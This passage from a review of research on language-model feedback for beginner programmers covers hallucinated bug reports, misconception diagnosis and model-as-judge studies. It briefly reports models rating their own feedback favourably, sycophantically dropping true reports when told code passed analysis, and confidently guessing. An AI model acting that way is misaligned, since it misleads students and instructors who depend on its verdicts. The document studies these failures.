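The results from 2023 and 2024 are history, but they show which mistakes shrank as models improved. In the study by Hellas and colleagues, GPT-3.5 found at least one real issue in 82% of the 150 programs and every issue in 55%. It reported an issue that did not exist in 48%. (The paper's abstract gives 90%, 57% and 40%, which come from a first sample of 30 programs.)

GPT-3.5's performance varied widely between exercises. When students had to print a list in reverse, it found every issue in all ten sampled programs, but in four of them it also reported an issue that didn't exist, such as an extra closing brace. When they had to print the difference between two numbers, it found every issue in only one of ten programs and reported nonexistent issues in nine. Nearly all its replies sounded confident, including those that were completely wrong.

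GPT-4 gave better hints than ChatGPT but fell well short of a good tutor. Phung and colleagues had the two tutors write hints as well, and each judged only the other's. The tutors' hints met the standard 92% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 18% for ChatGPT.

Azaiz and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate feedback three times for each of 55 submissions from a first-year Java course at LMU Munich, producing 165 texts. The feedback was fully correct and complete in 52% of cases, up from 31% for GPT-3.5 in earlier work on the same collection of student programs. GPT-4 Turbo was right about whether a program was correct 84% of the time, so many of the flawed texts still had the right verdict. In 22% of the texts, the feedback contradicted itself or its own sample solution. One text described starting a loop counter at 0 as a logical error but then stated that the program printed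 the same numbers anyway.

The fixes were much better than the explanations. Applying GPT-4 Turbo's corrections produced a fully correct program in all but two cases. This result is less useful for teaching than it sounds, because 80% of the texts contained a complete solution. The typical text was 360 words long, and some advised first-year students on topics they had probably not studied yet, such as concurrent access.

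The 52% found by Azaiz and colleagues is a share of whole feedback texts, while the 63% found by Silva and Costa is a share of single hints, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If each hint has a 63% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, two hints will both be right only about 40% of the time. Longer feedback therefore looks worse when experts grade it as a whole, even if each statement is as reliable as those in shorter feedback.

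Giving a model test results may reduce errors in its feedback. Silva and Costa cite a 2024 study by Jacobs and Jaschke, who gave GPT-4 the compiler output and unit test results along with each student's program. Experts found incorrect suggestions in 12% of 137 replies and hallucinations in 6%. These rates are low for that period, but the programs differed from those in other studies, and nobody ran the same model without the test results for comparison.

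### Sorting errors into types

Instructors may also want to know which types of error are common in their class, but the types overlap. Lee and colleagues used 86 faulty programs from an introductory course on the Aizu Online Judge, a programming website. They tried to solve the overlap problem by telling the model how their ten error types are related. Some errors cause others. For example, a program that reads its input wrongly will probably compute and print the wrong result too. Other errors fit two definitions, such as a wrong operation inside an `if` condition, which is both a computation error and a condition error.

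Lee and colleagues therefore ranked the types and used the higher-ranked one when two applied. A function error outranks a loop error, so the misplaced `return` in `largest` would count as a function error. The prompt defined each type and described cases that might seem to fit but belonged elsewhere.

With these descriptions, GPT-3.5 recognised the labelled type in 48 of the 86 programs (56%), up from 30 (35%) without them. The relations may not explain the improvement, because the weaker prompt also lacked the definitions. GPT-4 reached 86% with the descriptions, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it without them. GPT-3.5 answered yes or no about one type at a time, so part of its improvement could come from answering yes more often. Lee and colleagues don't report how often it named wrong types under the weaker prompt.

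The gain was also uneven. GPT-3.5 recognised 8 of 10 output errors, up from 2, but its score for loop errors stayed at 5 of 10, and its score for computation errors fell from 6 of 9 to 4. GPT-4 found only 5 of the 9 computation errors. Lee and colleagues suggest that computation errors are hard to find because they can occur almost anywhere, while input errors always occur where the program reads its input. Errors would probably be harder to identify in real classes, because the study kept only programs whose classification two annotators had agreed on.

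### Studies from 2026

A search in December 2026 found no published study in which experts checked the strongest current models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, on real beginners' programs. The low false-alarm rates that Farrag measured for newer models have therefore not yet been confirmed on student code.

For *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) collected 170 questions that students had asked about their own code in a Python course, and an expert wrote a reference answer to each. One student, who was calculating the distance between two points on the globe, couldn't see why the answer was slightly off. The program called `math.radians(x1)` but never stored the result, so the angle stayed in degrees. Gemini 3 Flash's answers scored higher than the course staff's original replies, which were often written under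 time pressure.

However, the judge was another model, which rated each answer from 0 to 5 by how well it covered the expert's main points. On 100 test answers, the judge's score matched an expert's 55% of the time and was within one point 92% of the time. Agreement on new answers may be lower, because the researchers had used those same 100 answers to tune the judge's instructions. Coverage is also a poor measure of hallucinated errors, since an answer can make the expert's point and add a false one.

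Model judges tend to rate feedback generously, especially their own. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Koutcheme and colleagues had GPT-4 re-judge the GPT-3.5 replies from the Aalto course. GPT-4 rated the replies more favourably than the human experts had, and its kappa with them was only 0.40 on whether a reply contained a false issue. When GPT-4 judged its own feedback, it rated 99% of the feedback as meeting all three criteria. Chen and colleagues found a similar bias in OpenAI's o1, which rated its own feedback higher, and TAs' feedback lower, than human researchers did.

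Running code is a more reliable check than asking a second model. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), a model wrote test cases meant to expose the faults in students' lab submissions. For 66% of the tests, the student's program failed and a reference solution passed, as intended. The reference solution also failed another 24%, which showed that those tests were wrong, and the remaining 10% exposed no fault. A course could filter out the bad tests automatically before students see them.

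In *Fine-Tuning Models for Automated Code Review Feedback*, Kumar, Lones and colleagues (2026) had an instructor rate feedback from Code Llama, an older open model, and found that further training improved the feedback. But another model had written the buggy Java programs, each to illustrate a known type of mistake. The programs are therefore more like code with planted bugs than student work, which makes the instructor's ratings weak evidence about feedback on real student code.

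*CodeStylist* (Dickey, Vento and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built on GPT-4o that compares a program's style with a course's own written standard for naming, comments and layout. Seventeen TAs and one instructor from a C course at Purdue University tried it and estimated how much of its feedback was correct. Their estimates averaged 60.7% but ranged from 4% to 100%. Graduate TAs gave higher estimates (72% on average) than undergraduate TAs (54%).

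These estimates are impressions, not a measured error rate. The staff chose their own files, so some of the spread may come from differences between the programs, and nobody checked the feedback against an agreed list of violations. Still, 8 of the 14 staff who answered a question about the tool's challenges mentioned wrong, inconsistent or incomplete feedback. Some staff also objected to using a language model for rules that ordinary software can check exactly. Dickey and colleagues now recommend using fixed rules to detect those violations and the model only to explain them.

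Two more studies from 2026 compare human and machine feedback, though on written answers instead of programs. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) analysed comments by instructors and three commercial models on 3,041 answers to questions about software topics. On the weakest answers, which the instructors marked 0 to 2 out of 10, roughly half of the models' comments included praise, compared with 23% of the instructors' comments. The instructors pointed out a misunderstanding in 31% of their comments on these answers, and the models did so in 5% to 7% of theirs. Zhao and colleagues sorted the comments by keywords, counting words such as "incorrect" as signs of a misunderstanding, so some of the gap may be a difference in wording.

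In a study by Chen and colleagues, students in a Python course described in plain English what short pieces of code do, and nine TAs and o1 wrote feedback on 90 of these descriptions. Three researchers, who did not know which feedback came from o1, scored it out of 10 using a rubric that gave up to two points each for acknowledging what was right, identifying a problem, suggesting a next step, not revealing the answer, and a natural tone. Even after three practice rounds, the researchers agreed only moderately on whether feedback had identified a problem, with kappas of about 0.45.

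OpenAI's o1 averaged 8.5, and the TAs' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6. Only two of the nine TAs did better than o1. The researchers considered scores of at least 8 generally acceptable, and 79% of o1's feedback reached that level, compared with 62% of the TAs' feedback. The TAs had no time limit, so their everyday feedback may be worse. More experienced TAs did not score higher.

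## Inferring misconceptions from code

A claim about what a student believes is harder to check than a hint about a faulty line. An instructor can check the hint by reading or running the code, but the code contains only the result of the student's thinking. The same wrong line can have any of the four causes that Hoq and colleagues take from earlier research. A misconception might be the belief that a variable keeps its old value after the program assigns a new one. A student with a flawed plan understands each construct but combines them into a method that can't work, such as a recursive function that mishandles the case where it should stop calling itself. A student who misreads the task may write a good program for a different exercise. A careless student knows the right operator but types `=` instead of `==`.

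Different causes of an error call for different help. A long explanation of how loops work helps a student with a misconception but wastes the time of one who made a typo. Evans and Lock (2025) studied how learners make sense of automated feedback on misconceptions and found that individual learners can view the same issue very differently.

Researchers disagree about what most often causes students' errors. Albrecht and Grabowski (2019), in *Sometimes It's Just Sloppiness*, inspected 12,371 submissions by 280 students in an introductory C course. They attributed a large share of the errors to carelessness and most of the rest to problems with strategy. Ettles, Luxton-Reilly and Denny (2018) found that misconceptions were the most frequent source of logic errors. But according to Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*,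 that study sorted errors only into algorithmic errors, misreadings and misconceptions. It had no category for carelessness, so any slips had to be counted under one of those three. Albrecht and Grabowski also counted syntax errors, where slips are probably more common.

### Two students, one wrong line

This function, shortened from an example in *McMining*, should multiply the whole numbers from 1 to `n`:

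```python
def factorial(n):
    fact = 1
    for i in range(n):
        fact = fact * i
    return fact
```

In Python, `range(4)` produces 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the first pass of the loop multiplies by 0 and `factorial(4)` returns 0 instead of 24.

Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, submit the same factorial program, which loops over `range(n)` and multiplies `fact` by `i` each time. Ana believes that `range(n)` produces the numbers from 1 to `n`. If it did, her program would be correct. Ben knows that `range(n)` starts at 0 and meant to write `fact * (i + 1)`, but forgot the `+ 1`. Because the files are identical, a grader that sees only the code can't tell the students apart, however strong the model is. If it tells both students that they misunderstand `range`, it is wrong about Ben.

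More evidence can separate them:

| Further evidence | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A program that adds the numbers from 1 to `n` | Loops over `range(n)` again | Loops over `range(1, n + 1)` |
| A tracing question: what does `for i in range(3): print(i)` print? | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| An interview: "Talk me through your loop" | Explains that `i` starts at 1 | Notices the missing `+ 1` |

The tracing question works only because the two beliefs lead to different answers. If the instructor asked how many numbers the loop prints, both students would correctly answer three. An interview gives the most detailed evidence but takes far more staff time than the other two methods.

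A second program helps distinguish a misconception from a slip, because a misconception should keep causing the same mistake. Suppose one student in ten shares Ana's belief, that these students make the mistake in 90% of the programs where it could appear, and that everyone else makes it in 10%. After one faulty program, the chance that the student has the misconception is 50%, because 9% of all students have the belief and make the mistake, and another 9% make it without the belief. A second faulty program raises the chance to 90%, and a correct one lowers it to 10%. This assumes that slips in different programs are independent, which isn't true if Ben copies his old loop into the new exercise.

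Researchers who catalogue misconceptions use more than students' code. In *A Curated Inventory of Programming Language Misconceptions*, Chiodini, Moreno Santos and colleagues (2021) collected 198 entries for Java, JavaScript and Python over more than a decade. They gave more weight to oral exams, video observations and students' statements about programming than to finished programs. Their inventory lists the symptoms of a misconception, such as typical faulty code, separately from the belief.

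Chiodini and colleagues define a programming language misconception as a statement that the language's rules can disprove, so whether a belief is false depends on the language. In Python, `a == b == c` tests whether all three values are equal, as in mathematics, but in Java it compares `c` with the true-or-false result of `a == b`. Two of the researchers independently applied the definition to their own inventory and two older collections, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.66. Only 26 of the 126 items in one of the older collections met the definition, and many of the others described a symptom or a general difficulty.

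Experts can also fail to imagine what students believe. *Identifying and Correcting Programming Language Behavior Misconceptions* (Lu and Krishnamurthi, 2024) gives this as a reason for building an instrument to detect misconceptions, based on several years of student work.

### Simulated students with planted misconceptions

In *McMining*, Al-Hossami and Bunescu tested whether a model can infer a student's misconception from several of their programs. The model receives the programs and the exercise texts. It must describe in a sentence the false belief that the programs suggest, or answer that it finds none. It has no list of misconceptions to choose from.

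Scoring such answers requires knowing what the student believed. Al-Hossami and Bunescu therefore simulated the students, in four steps:

1. They wrote descriptions of 67 misconceptions about Python, most of them adapted from published collections. Three were deliberately odd inventions, such as the belief that a variable whose name contains a vowel can store only text.
2. For each misconception, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct solutions to 25 exercises and told it to rewrite them as a student with that belief would. This made 1,675 combinations. The model declined 498 of them because the misconception didn't apply, as when a belief about loops met a program without a loop.
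3. The same model judged whether the other 1,177 programs really showed the misconception, and rejected 114. That left 1,063 programs. In a sample of 88 programs, human assessment agreed with the model's judgment 96.6% of the time.
4. They kept the original correct solution for every declined or rejected combination, and divided all 1,675 programs into 339 sets of four to eight. Each set stands for one student, who has either one misconception or none.

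They then compared two ways of finding the misconception. In one, the model reads all the programs in a set together and looks for a shared pattern. In the other, it reads each program separately, and the most frequent diagnosis wins. GPT-5 judged whether each answer matched the planted misconception. The models, all from 2025, had these accuracies:

| Model | Programs together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
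| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 81.4% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 76.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 73.9% |

The best result, 81.4%, came from reading the programs together. (The *McMining* preprint of October 2025 gives 82.0%.) Al-Hossami and Bunescu conclude that several programs are better than one, but three of the six configurations in their table did better with one program at a time. That method also uses the whole set, since it ends with a vote, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a model does with a single program.

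Accuracy varied greatly between misconceptions. The models recognised the belief that `=` tests for equality in over 95% of cases, but false beliefs about operator precedence in only 42% to 50%. However, writing `=` for `==` may not reflect a misconception, and Hoq and colleagues use it as an example of carelessness. In McMining it counts as a misconception because Claude had instructions to write code as a student with that belief would.

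This points to a gap in the benchmark, whose simulated students either have a misconception or submit correct code. None makes a slip, misreads an exercise or follows a bad plan, so a model never has to distinguish a misconception from another cause of error, as it would with Ana and Ben. The 81.4% measures how well a model can name the misconception when there almost certainly is one.

When students had no misconception, the models often reported one anyway. The best configuration was right about only 59.3% of the sets in which every program was correct. (The paper gives the number of these sets as 60, but its percentages fit only 86, which would mean 35 false reports.) Many of the false reports treated inefficient style as a misconception, such as counting through a list by hand instead of using Python's `enumerate()`. Al-Hossami and Bunescu suggest running the tests first and leaving out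 students whose programs all pass. That would remove most of these false reports, but it would also hide every misconception that produces working code.

Some answers described a plausible misconception that was not the planted one. If a model judge agreed that the code showed it, Al-Hossami and Bunescu counted it as a new discovery, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning made 41 of these. One came from a function that ends by dividing by 6:

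```python
def tetrahedral_number(n):
    return (n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) / 6
```

The result is always a whole number, but Python's `/` operator returns it as a decimal, such as 35.0. Claude proposed that the student believes `/` gives an integer whenever the division leaves no remainder. Some students probably believe this, but a programmer who knows what `/` does could write the same line, because Python treats 35.0 and 35 as equal, and there was no student to ask. The 41 discoveries are useful suggestions for a catalogue, and an instructor could test them with a tracing question. They also raise the reported accuracy, since the scoring counts them as correct.

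Al-Hossami and Bunescu acknowledge that real students may have several misconceptions at once, and they leave tests on real submissions to future work. Another possible problem is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 both inserted the misconceptions and scored best at finding them. GPT-5 was the judge, so Claude did not mark its own answers, but Claude may still have had an advantage because the code followed its own version of what a confused student writes.

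Some of that code was unlike anything a student would write. To plant a misconception about `or` in a program that looks for palindromes, Claude added a second condition to a test that was already complete. Al-Hossami and Bunescu explain that the model copied the pattern of the misconception without adopting the point of view of someone who believes it.

Keramati and colleagues compared simulated errors with real ones more directly. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write faulty Java programs for 37 exercises, and mixed 196 of these with 205 faulty programs by students. Two annotators, who didn't know the source of each program, judged 84% of Claude's programs to be student work. They also rated Claude's errors as more plausible than the students' (4.27 against 3.78 out of 5).

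Claude's errors fit the seven named error types more often than the students' did. Nearly half of Claude's were faulty conditions, and only 7.1% fit none of the types, compared with 28.3% of the students' programs, which often had several faults at once or took the wrong approach altogether. Some of this difference arose because the prompt asked Claude for exactly one logic error per program. McMining's instructions similarly called for one misconception per simulated student, so accuracy on real submissions is likely to be lower, though nobody has measured by how much.

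### Wrong answers to tracing questions

A tracing question removes some of the ambiguity, because its author can choose code for which a particular false belief leads to a particular wrong answer. Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, tested 13 models on such questions. One of them asks what a program like this one prints:

```python
scores = []
if len(scores) > 0 and scores[0] == 10:
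    print("perfect start")
else:
    print("keep going")
```

The answer is "keep going". The list is empty, so the condition before `and` is false and Python skips the condition after it. A student who thinks Python always evaluates both conditions will expect an error, because an empty list has no first element.

Yeltekin and Bauer took 30 Python misconceptions from the inventory of Chiodini and colleagues. Claude Fable 5 wrote a multiple-choice and a true-or-false question for each, and manual review led to changes in four of the 60. The researchers then gave each model a question with the wrong answer that the misconception would produce, and asked it to name the misconception. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, picking the right one from the list of 30 in 98.3% of cases and describing it correctly without the list in 91.7%. The other five commercial models scored at least 91.7% with the list and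 at least 85% without it. Small open models did much worse, and the weakest scored about 55% on both tasks.

These results suggest that current models know the common misconceptions well and can connect them to their consequences. But every wrong answer in the test was designed to come from a misconception, whereas real students also guess. A student who guesses on a true-or-false question will give the misconception's answer half the time. When the models had no list to choose from, all 13 diagnosed misconceptions more accurately from true-or-false answers than from multiple-choice ones, even though a real student's true-or-false answer is weaker evidence of a misconception.

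Yeltekin and Bauer also told the models to answer as if they had the misconception. Claude Opus 5 gave the expected wrong answer 96.7% of the time. Qwen3-coder, an open model specialised for programming, did so only 45% of the time and usually gave the correct answer instead. In its written reasoning, it began with the false belief and then switched to solving the problem. The general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size gave the expected wrong answer 86.7% of the time. A model that is good at writing code isn't necessarily good at diagnosing misconceptions, which requires a similar skill because the model has to work out what a program would do if the student's belief were true.

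### Students' own explanations

A student's explanation of a program, like an interview, shows what the student believes more directly than code does. If Ana writes that the loop multiplies by 1, then 2, and so on up to `n`, a grader can see what she thinks the loop does. To use this evidence, a model has to recognise both correct and faulty explanations.

*Can LLMs Identify Gaps and Misconceptions in Students' Code Explanations?* (Oli, Banjade and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral on simulated student explanations of short Java and Python programs. The researchers made these by altering explanations written by experts for Java and by GPT-4 for Python. To simulate correct answers, they made only small changes, such as adding typos or substituting synonyms. For incomplete answers, they deleted two consecutive sentences. For incorrect ones, they planted a logic error in the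 program, such as an off-by-one loop, and changed the explanation to describe the faulty version. They prompted each model to identify what was wrong or missing, and to write one line of praise if the explanation was correct apart from minor issues.

The models often failed to follow that last instruction. For 27% of the correct and complete explanations, they reported nonexistent problems or flagged superficial matters such as formatting. The researchers also checked by hand a sample of explanations that were mostly correct but had small mistakes such as typos, and the models had reported nonexistent problems for 34% of them. The models sometimes criticised the program, which the student had not written.

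They also had trouble identifying real problems. Three graduate students rated feedback on 220 explanations and found that GPT-4, with a simple prompt, accurately identified the error or gap in less than half of cases. Further training on examples of good and bad feedback brought Llama 3 and Mistral to between 62% and 67%. These models are several generations old, and the simulated explanations were longer and more orderly than most beginners' answers, so these rates are a poor guide to current performance. The risk still matters for any course that uses explanations to diagnose misconceptions. If the model invents a problem in Ben's correct explanation, including that explanation makes his diagnosis less accurate.

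### Patterns across a class

An instructor can plan the next lecture without knowing what each student believes. It may be enough to know that 40 students looped over `range(n)` where they needed the numbers from 1 to `n`. A shared misconception or an unclear exercise is a more likely cause than 40 separate slips, and the instructor can quickly explain `range` to everyone.

In 2024, Fwa had ChatGPT describe and count the errors in students' lab tests, then grouped similar descriptions into clusters to look for misconceptions. The high accuracy Fwa reported applies only to the errors, and inferring what students believed from a cluster of errors still required interpretation.

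Models have come fairly close to human consistency at naming errors, which is easier than inferring the misconceptions behind them. In *KASER* (2026), a study of simulated student errors, human annotators and OpenAI's o4-mini selected the errors in programs from a fixed list. The model agreed with the humans at an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 means identical selections, and the humans agreed with each other at 0.81. The error types of Lee and colleagues also describe what is wrong with the code, but not why the student wrote it.

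### A detector trained on student programs

Hoq and colleagues instead propose a small neural network that learns from students' programs which pieces of code tend to make a program wrong. It doesn't generate text. For training, it needs only a large number of submissions and whether each passed its tests.

The software first converts a program into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the code fit inside one another. An `if` statement, for example, has a branch for its condition and another for the code it controls. The network takes every subtree, from a small expression to a large block, and turns it into a list of numbers, or vector. It then gives each subtree *i* a weight between 0 and 1:

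*aᵢ* = σ(*sᵢ* · *v*)

Here *sᵢ* is the vector for the subtree, *v* is a learned vector shared by all programs, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network combines the subtree vectors using these weights to predict whether the program is correct. As training improves the predictions, subtrees that help to distinguish wrong programs from correct ones should receive higher weights. When the network predicts that a program is wrong, the program's highly weighted subtrees are the candidates for the logic errors.

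An earlier version of the network used weights that had to add up to 1, so a serious error could take most of the weight and hide other errors. The sigmoid function lets several subtrees have high weights at once. This also led to more false reports, so Hoq and colleagues added a small penalty for intermediate weights, which pushes the network to select a few subtrees and ignore the rest.

Their Java course had 57,670 submissions, of which 47,764 compiled. They trained the network on 80% of those, and it judged 87% of programs correctly. A test suite does this better, so the useful output is the highlighted code.

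Two experts checked the highlights. In one exercise, students computed a speeding fine, with a speed limit five units higher on the driver's birthday. The experts marked the logic errors in all 957 wrong submissions, which had 2.6 errors on average and as many as ten. The network highlighted 96% of these errors and found every error in 86% of the programs. 90% of its highlights contained an error. In four other exercises, with 200 wrong programs each, it found 83% to 97% of the errors, and 82% to 92% of its highlights contained an error.

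These are strong results on real student code, but the test favoured the network in two ways. First, the experts marked every wrong submission to the speeding exercise, so most of those programs must also have been in the training data, although the network never saw the experts' marks. Second, a highlight counts as right if it contains an error, and a large block is more likely to contain one than a single expression is.

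Hoq and colleagues also didn't compare the network with a language model on the same programs, so their paper doesn't show which is more reliable. They did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare their network with an older one called code2vec, because expert labelling took too much work. The network also has a disadvantage with new exercises, which have no past submissions to learn from.

The network highlights code without explaining it, so the experts had to name the causes. They classified each error as a misconception, a flawed strategy or a "compilable syntactic error", such as typing `&` for `&&`, which compiles in Java. By the second round of labelling, their kappa was 0.92 for misconceptions and 0.86 for strategy. Kappa measures how well the experts agreed with each other, not whether they were right about the students. They had no category for carelessness, so they would have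 labelled Ben's missing `+ 1` a misconception or a flawed strategy. Hoq and colleagues leave automatic inference of misconceptions from errors for future work.

They do suggest recognising carelessness by following each student over many exercises. If a student has often used a construct correctly, a later mistake with it is more likely to be a slip or a misreading. They didn't test this idea, but they used the network's program vectors to predict whether a student's next attempt would succeed. When comparing an attempt that succeeded with one that failed, this method rated the successful one as more likely to succeed about 72% of the time, compared with 66% for a method that used only past results. A student's earlier code therefore contains some information about what the student can do, even if it doesn't identify a particular misconception.

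## Why models report errors that are not there

A model can report a hallucinated error for several reasons. Take the correct version of `largest`, with the `return` line moved out of the loop:

```python
def largest(values):
    best = values[0]
    for v in values:
        if v > best:
            best = v
    return best
```

It works for any list that contains at least one number. The complaints below are invented, and each illustrates a proposed cause:

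| Complaint | Proposed cause |
|---|---|
| The loop never reaches the last value. | The model predicts what the code does without running it. |
| The function crashes on an empty list. | The exercise doesn't say whether a list can be empty. |
| The student should use `max()`. | The model doesn't know that the course has not taught `max()` yet. |
| The function doesn't check that the values are numbers. | The model expects the habits of professional programmers. |
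| The loop should start at the second value. | The code looks different from the solutions the model has seen. |
| Any of the above | The prompt asked for a list of errors, which presumes that there are some. |

### The reasons models give

Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that their five models gave for rejecting programs labelled correct:

| Main reason given | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
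| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 2,018 | 48.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the exercise never stated | 589 | 14.1% |
| A boundary is wrong, such as `<` for `<=` | 553 | 13.2% |
| The program breaks a stated requirement, which the model has misread | 492 | 11.7% |
| All other reasons | 538 | 12.8% |

The most common false error report was that the algorithm was wrong, often with no example of an input on which it would fail. False reports about speed, style or rounding were rare.

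These stated reasons may differ from the actual causes. A model could write that the algorithm is wrong because it misread a loop or because it assumed there must be a fault. Some of the reasons were also true, since Farrag later found real defects in many of the programs labelled correct.

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) looked for causes by reading the models' mistaken verdicts. Eight models, all now outdated, judged whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions matched their written descriptions. Developers had written some of the code, and the same eight models had written the rest. The researchers used test suites to check the verdicts, after removing exercises whose reference solution failed its own tests or whose tests accepted a function that did nothing.

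They then drew 15 false alarms and 15 missed errors at random from each model, for a total of 120 of each. (The paper calls false alarms "false negatives" because it treats "correct" as the positive verdict.) In 33% of the false alarms, the model criticised statements that were not in the code or reported a requirement as missing when the code met it. In 19%, it misunderstood a statement that was in the code. Three small models whose verdicts were close to worthless produced 45 of the 120 false alarms, so the percentages may be quite different for a good model.

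### Predicting instead of running

A model that can't run a program has to predict each step, and mistakes accumulate. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and the steps are independent, it gets a 100-step trace right about 90% of the time. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning* (2025) manually reviews one agent's mistakes and finds false assumptions about what code does and how library functions behave, as well as answers that overlooked part of the problem.

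The best current models rarely make such mistakes on short programs. Yeltekin and Bauer also had their 13 models solve the tracing questions, and all six commercial models answered all 60 correctly. When they had to write the output, they got between 25 and 27 of 27 right. The weakest open model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, got 50 of 60 and 17 of 27.

Each of these programs tests a single idea, so models could still mispredict what a longer student program does. But misprediction probably explains few of the false alarms that strong models raise on short exercises. Farrag's experiment also suggests this, since showing models the program's actual output on the exercise's examples removed few false alarms. Misprediction matters more for courses that use small models.

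### What the prompt leaves out

When an exercise is ambiguous, a model has to choose an interpretation, and the reference label may be based on a different one. Crupi and colleagues attribute 27% of the 120 missed errors to ambiguous requirements. In those cases, the model accepted a faulty program because the description left out or obscured something that the tests required. The 27% does not cover false alarms.

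Ambiguous exercises should also cause false alarms, because a model can fill a gap in the text with its own requirement. Jin and Chen's models added a requirement in 14.1% of explanations, which fits this account. However, a model can also invent a requirement when the text is clear, and the classification doesn't separate the two cases. Farrag's study gives more direct evidence, since some of the disputed exercises were too ambiguous to determine who was right.

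Even a clear exercise text contains little information about the course. The teachers interviewed for *Partnering with AI* (2025), a study of a feedback system for programming classes, saw this as a limit of the model's feedback. One said that the right response "totally depends on where you are in your lesson", and another would answer a certain question only if the class had already discussed it. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) found that, of the 31 messages students rated poor, 12 had criticised code written in the same way as the course's own examples.

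Adding course documents to the prompt may not be enough, because a model can still misapply the rules in them. The style tool that Dickey and colleagues built had the course's written standard in its prompt, and staff still thought much of its feedback was wrong.

When an assignment leaves requirements unstated, models sometimes apply professional standards. They learn from a lot of code in which programmers check their inputs, write comments and avoid slow methods, and a reviewer at a software company might reasonably ask for all of these. GPT-4's reports of missing comments and header files in the experiment by MacNeil and colleagues fit this pattern.

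How often models complain about style or speed depends heavily on the question. MacNeil and colleagues asked for bugs in general, but Jin and Chen asked only whether the program met its requirement, and their models rarely made such complaints. Those models still rejected many correct programs, so professional habits can't be the main cause of false alarms when the question is narrow.

### Code that looks unusual

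Models tend to make more mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Beginners write unusual code. They choose names like `a1`, recheck conditions that are already true, and write out by hand what a library function does. A model that has mostly seen the standard solution might mistake the difference for an error.

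Crupi and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that models report false errors more often in code written by people than in code written by models. All eight models they tested marked down human-written code. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of them, rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which had passed their tests. Its false-alarm rate on correct Java code from all sources was 28%, so its rate on correct code written by models must have been below 28%.

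The researchers suggest that human code looks less natural to a model, but they didn't test this. Difficulty could also explain the gap, because the human solutions covered every exercise, while the models' correct solutions came only from exercises that some model could solve. Developers wrote the human solutions, and their code is probably closer to the training data than a beginner's.

Changing how a program looks without changing what it does gives a better test. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 had both accepted. They made a small change to each one, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, swapping two independent statements or renaming a variable. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. The researchers did not rerun the models on the unchanged functions, so some of these reversals may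 be ordinary variation between runs.

Names seem to matter especially. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed variables and functions while keeping the program's structure. Models generally did worse as the names became less informative or misleading, and neither special prompts nor further training removed the effect. A student's program that stores the largest value in a variable called `smallest` is confusing, but it still works.

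None of these experiments used beginners' programs, so unusual code is only a plausible cause of false alarms in a course. Nobody has measured how many it causes.

### Asking for faults

A prompt like "List the errors in this program" suggests that the program has errors. Jin and Chen's requests for explanations and fixes probably had a similar effect.

Some answers in their study contradicted themselves. GPT-4o gave 61 such answers, and in 93% of them it rejected the program but then wrote an explanation that supported it. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to change it. Gemini 2.0 Flash did the opposite in 88% of its 147 contradictory answers, accepting the program and then describing faults in it.

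The wording of a prompt can also suppress true reports. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested two models on code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong method. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 found half of the overlong methods. When the prompt claimed that the code had already passed an automatic analysis, both models almost stopped reporting smells. An instructor who tells the model that a program passed all its tests might therefore get fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

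Training may add to the problem by rewarding guesses. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that models optimised for such scores learn to give definite answers when they are unsure. This could explain why models confidently report faults that don't exist, but it doesn't explain why false alarms outnumber missed errors in so many experiments, since a model that guesses can also wrongly call a program correct.

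### What the theorem on hallucination rules out

Xu and colleagues prove that no LLM can be free of hallucinations, regardless of its design or how long it is trained. They treat a model as a computable function from input texts to output texts, and the ground truth as another function that gives the one correct output for each input. They say a model hallucinates if its output differs from the ground truth on at least one input.

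The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from set theory. Put all the models in a numbered list, with a separate entry for each stage of a model's training, and put all possible inputs in another. Then define the right answer to input 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the right answer to input 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on. If the inputs are programs and the answers are verdicts, the lists might begin like this:

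| | Program 0 | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **correct** | faulty | correct |
| Model 1 | correct | **correct** | faulty |
| Model 2 | faulty | faulty | **faulty** |
| Ground truth | faulty | faulty | correct |

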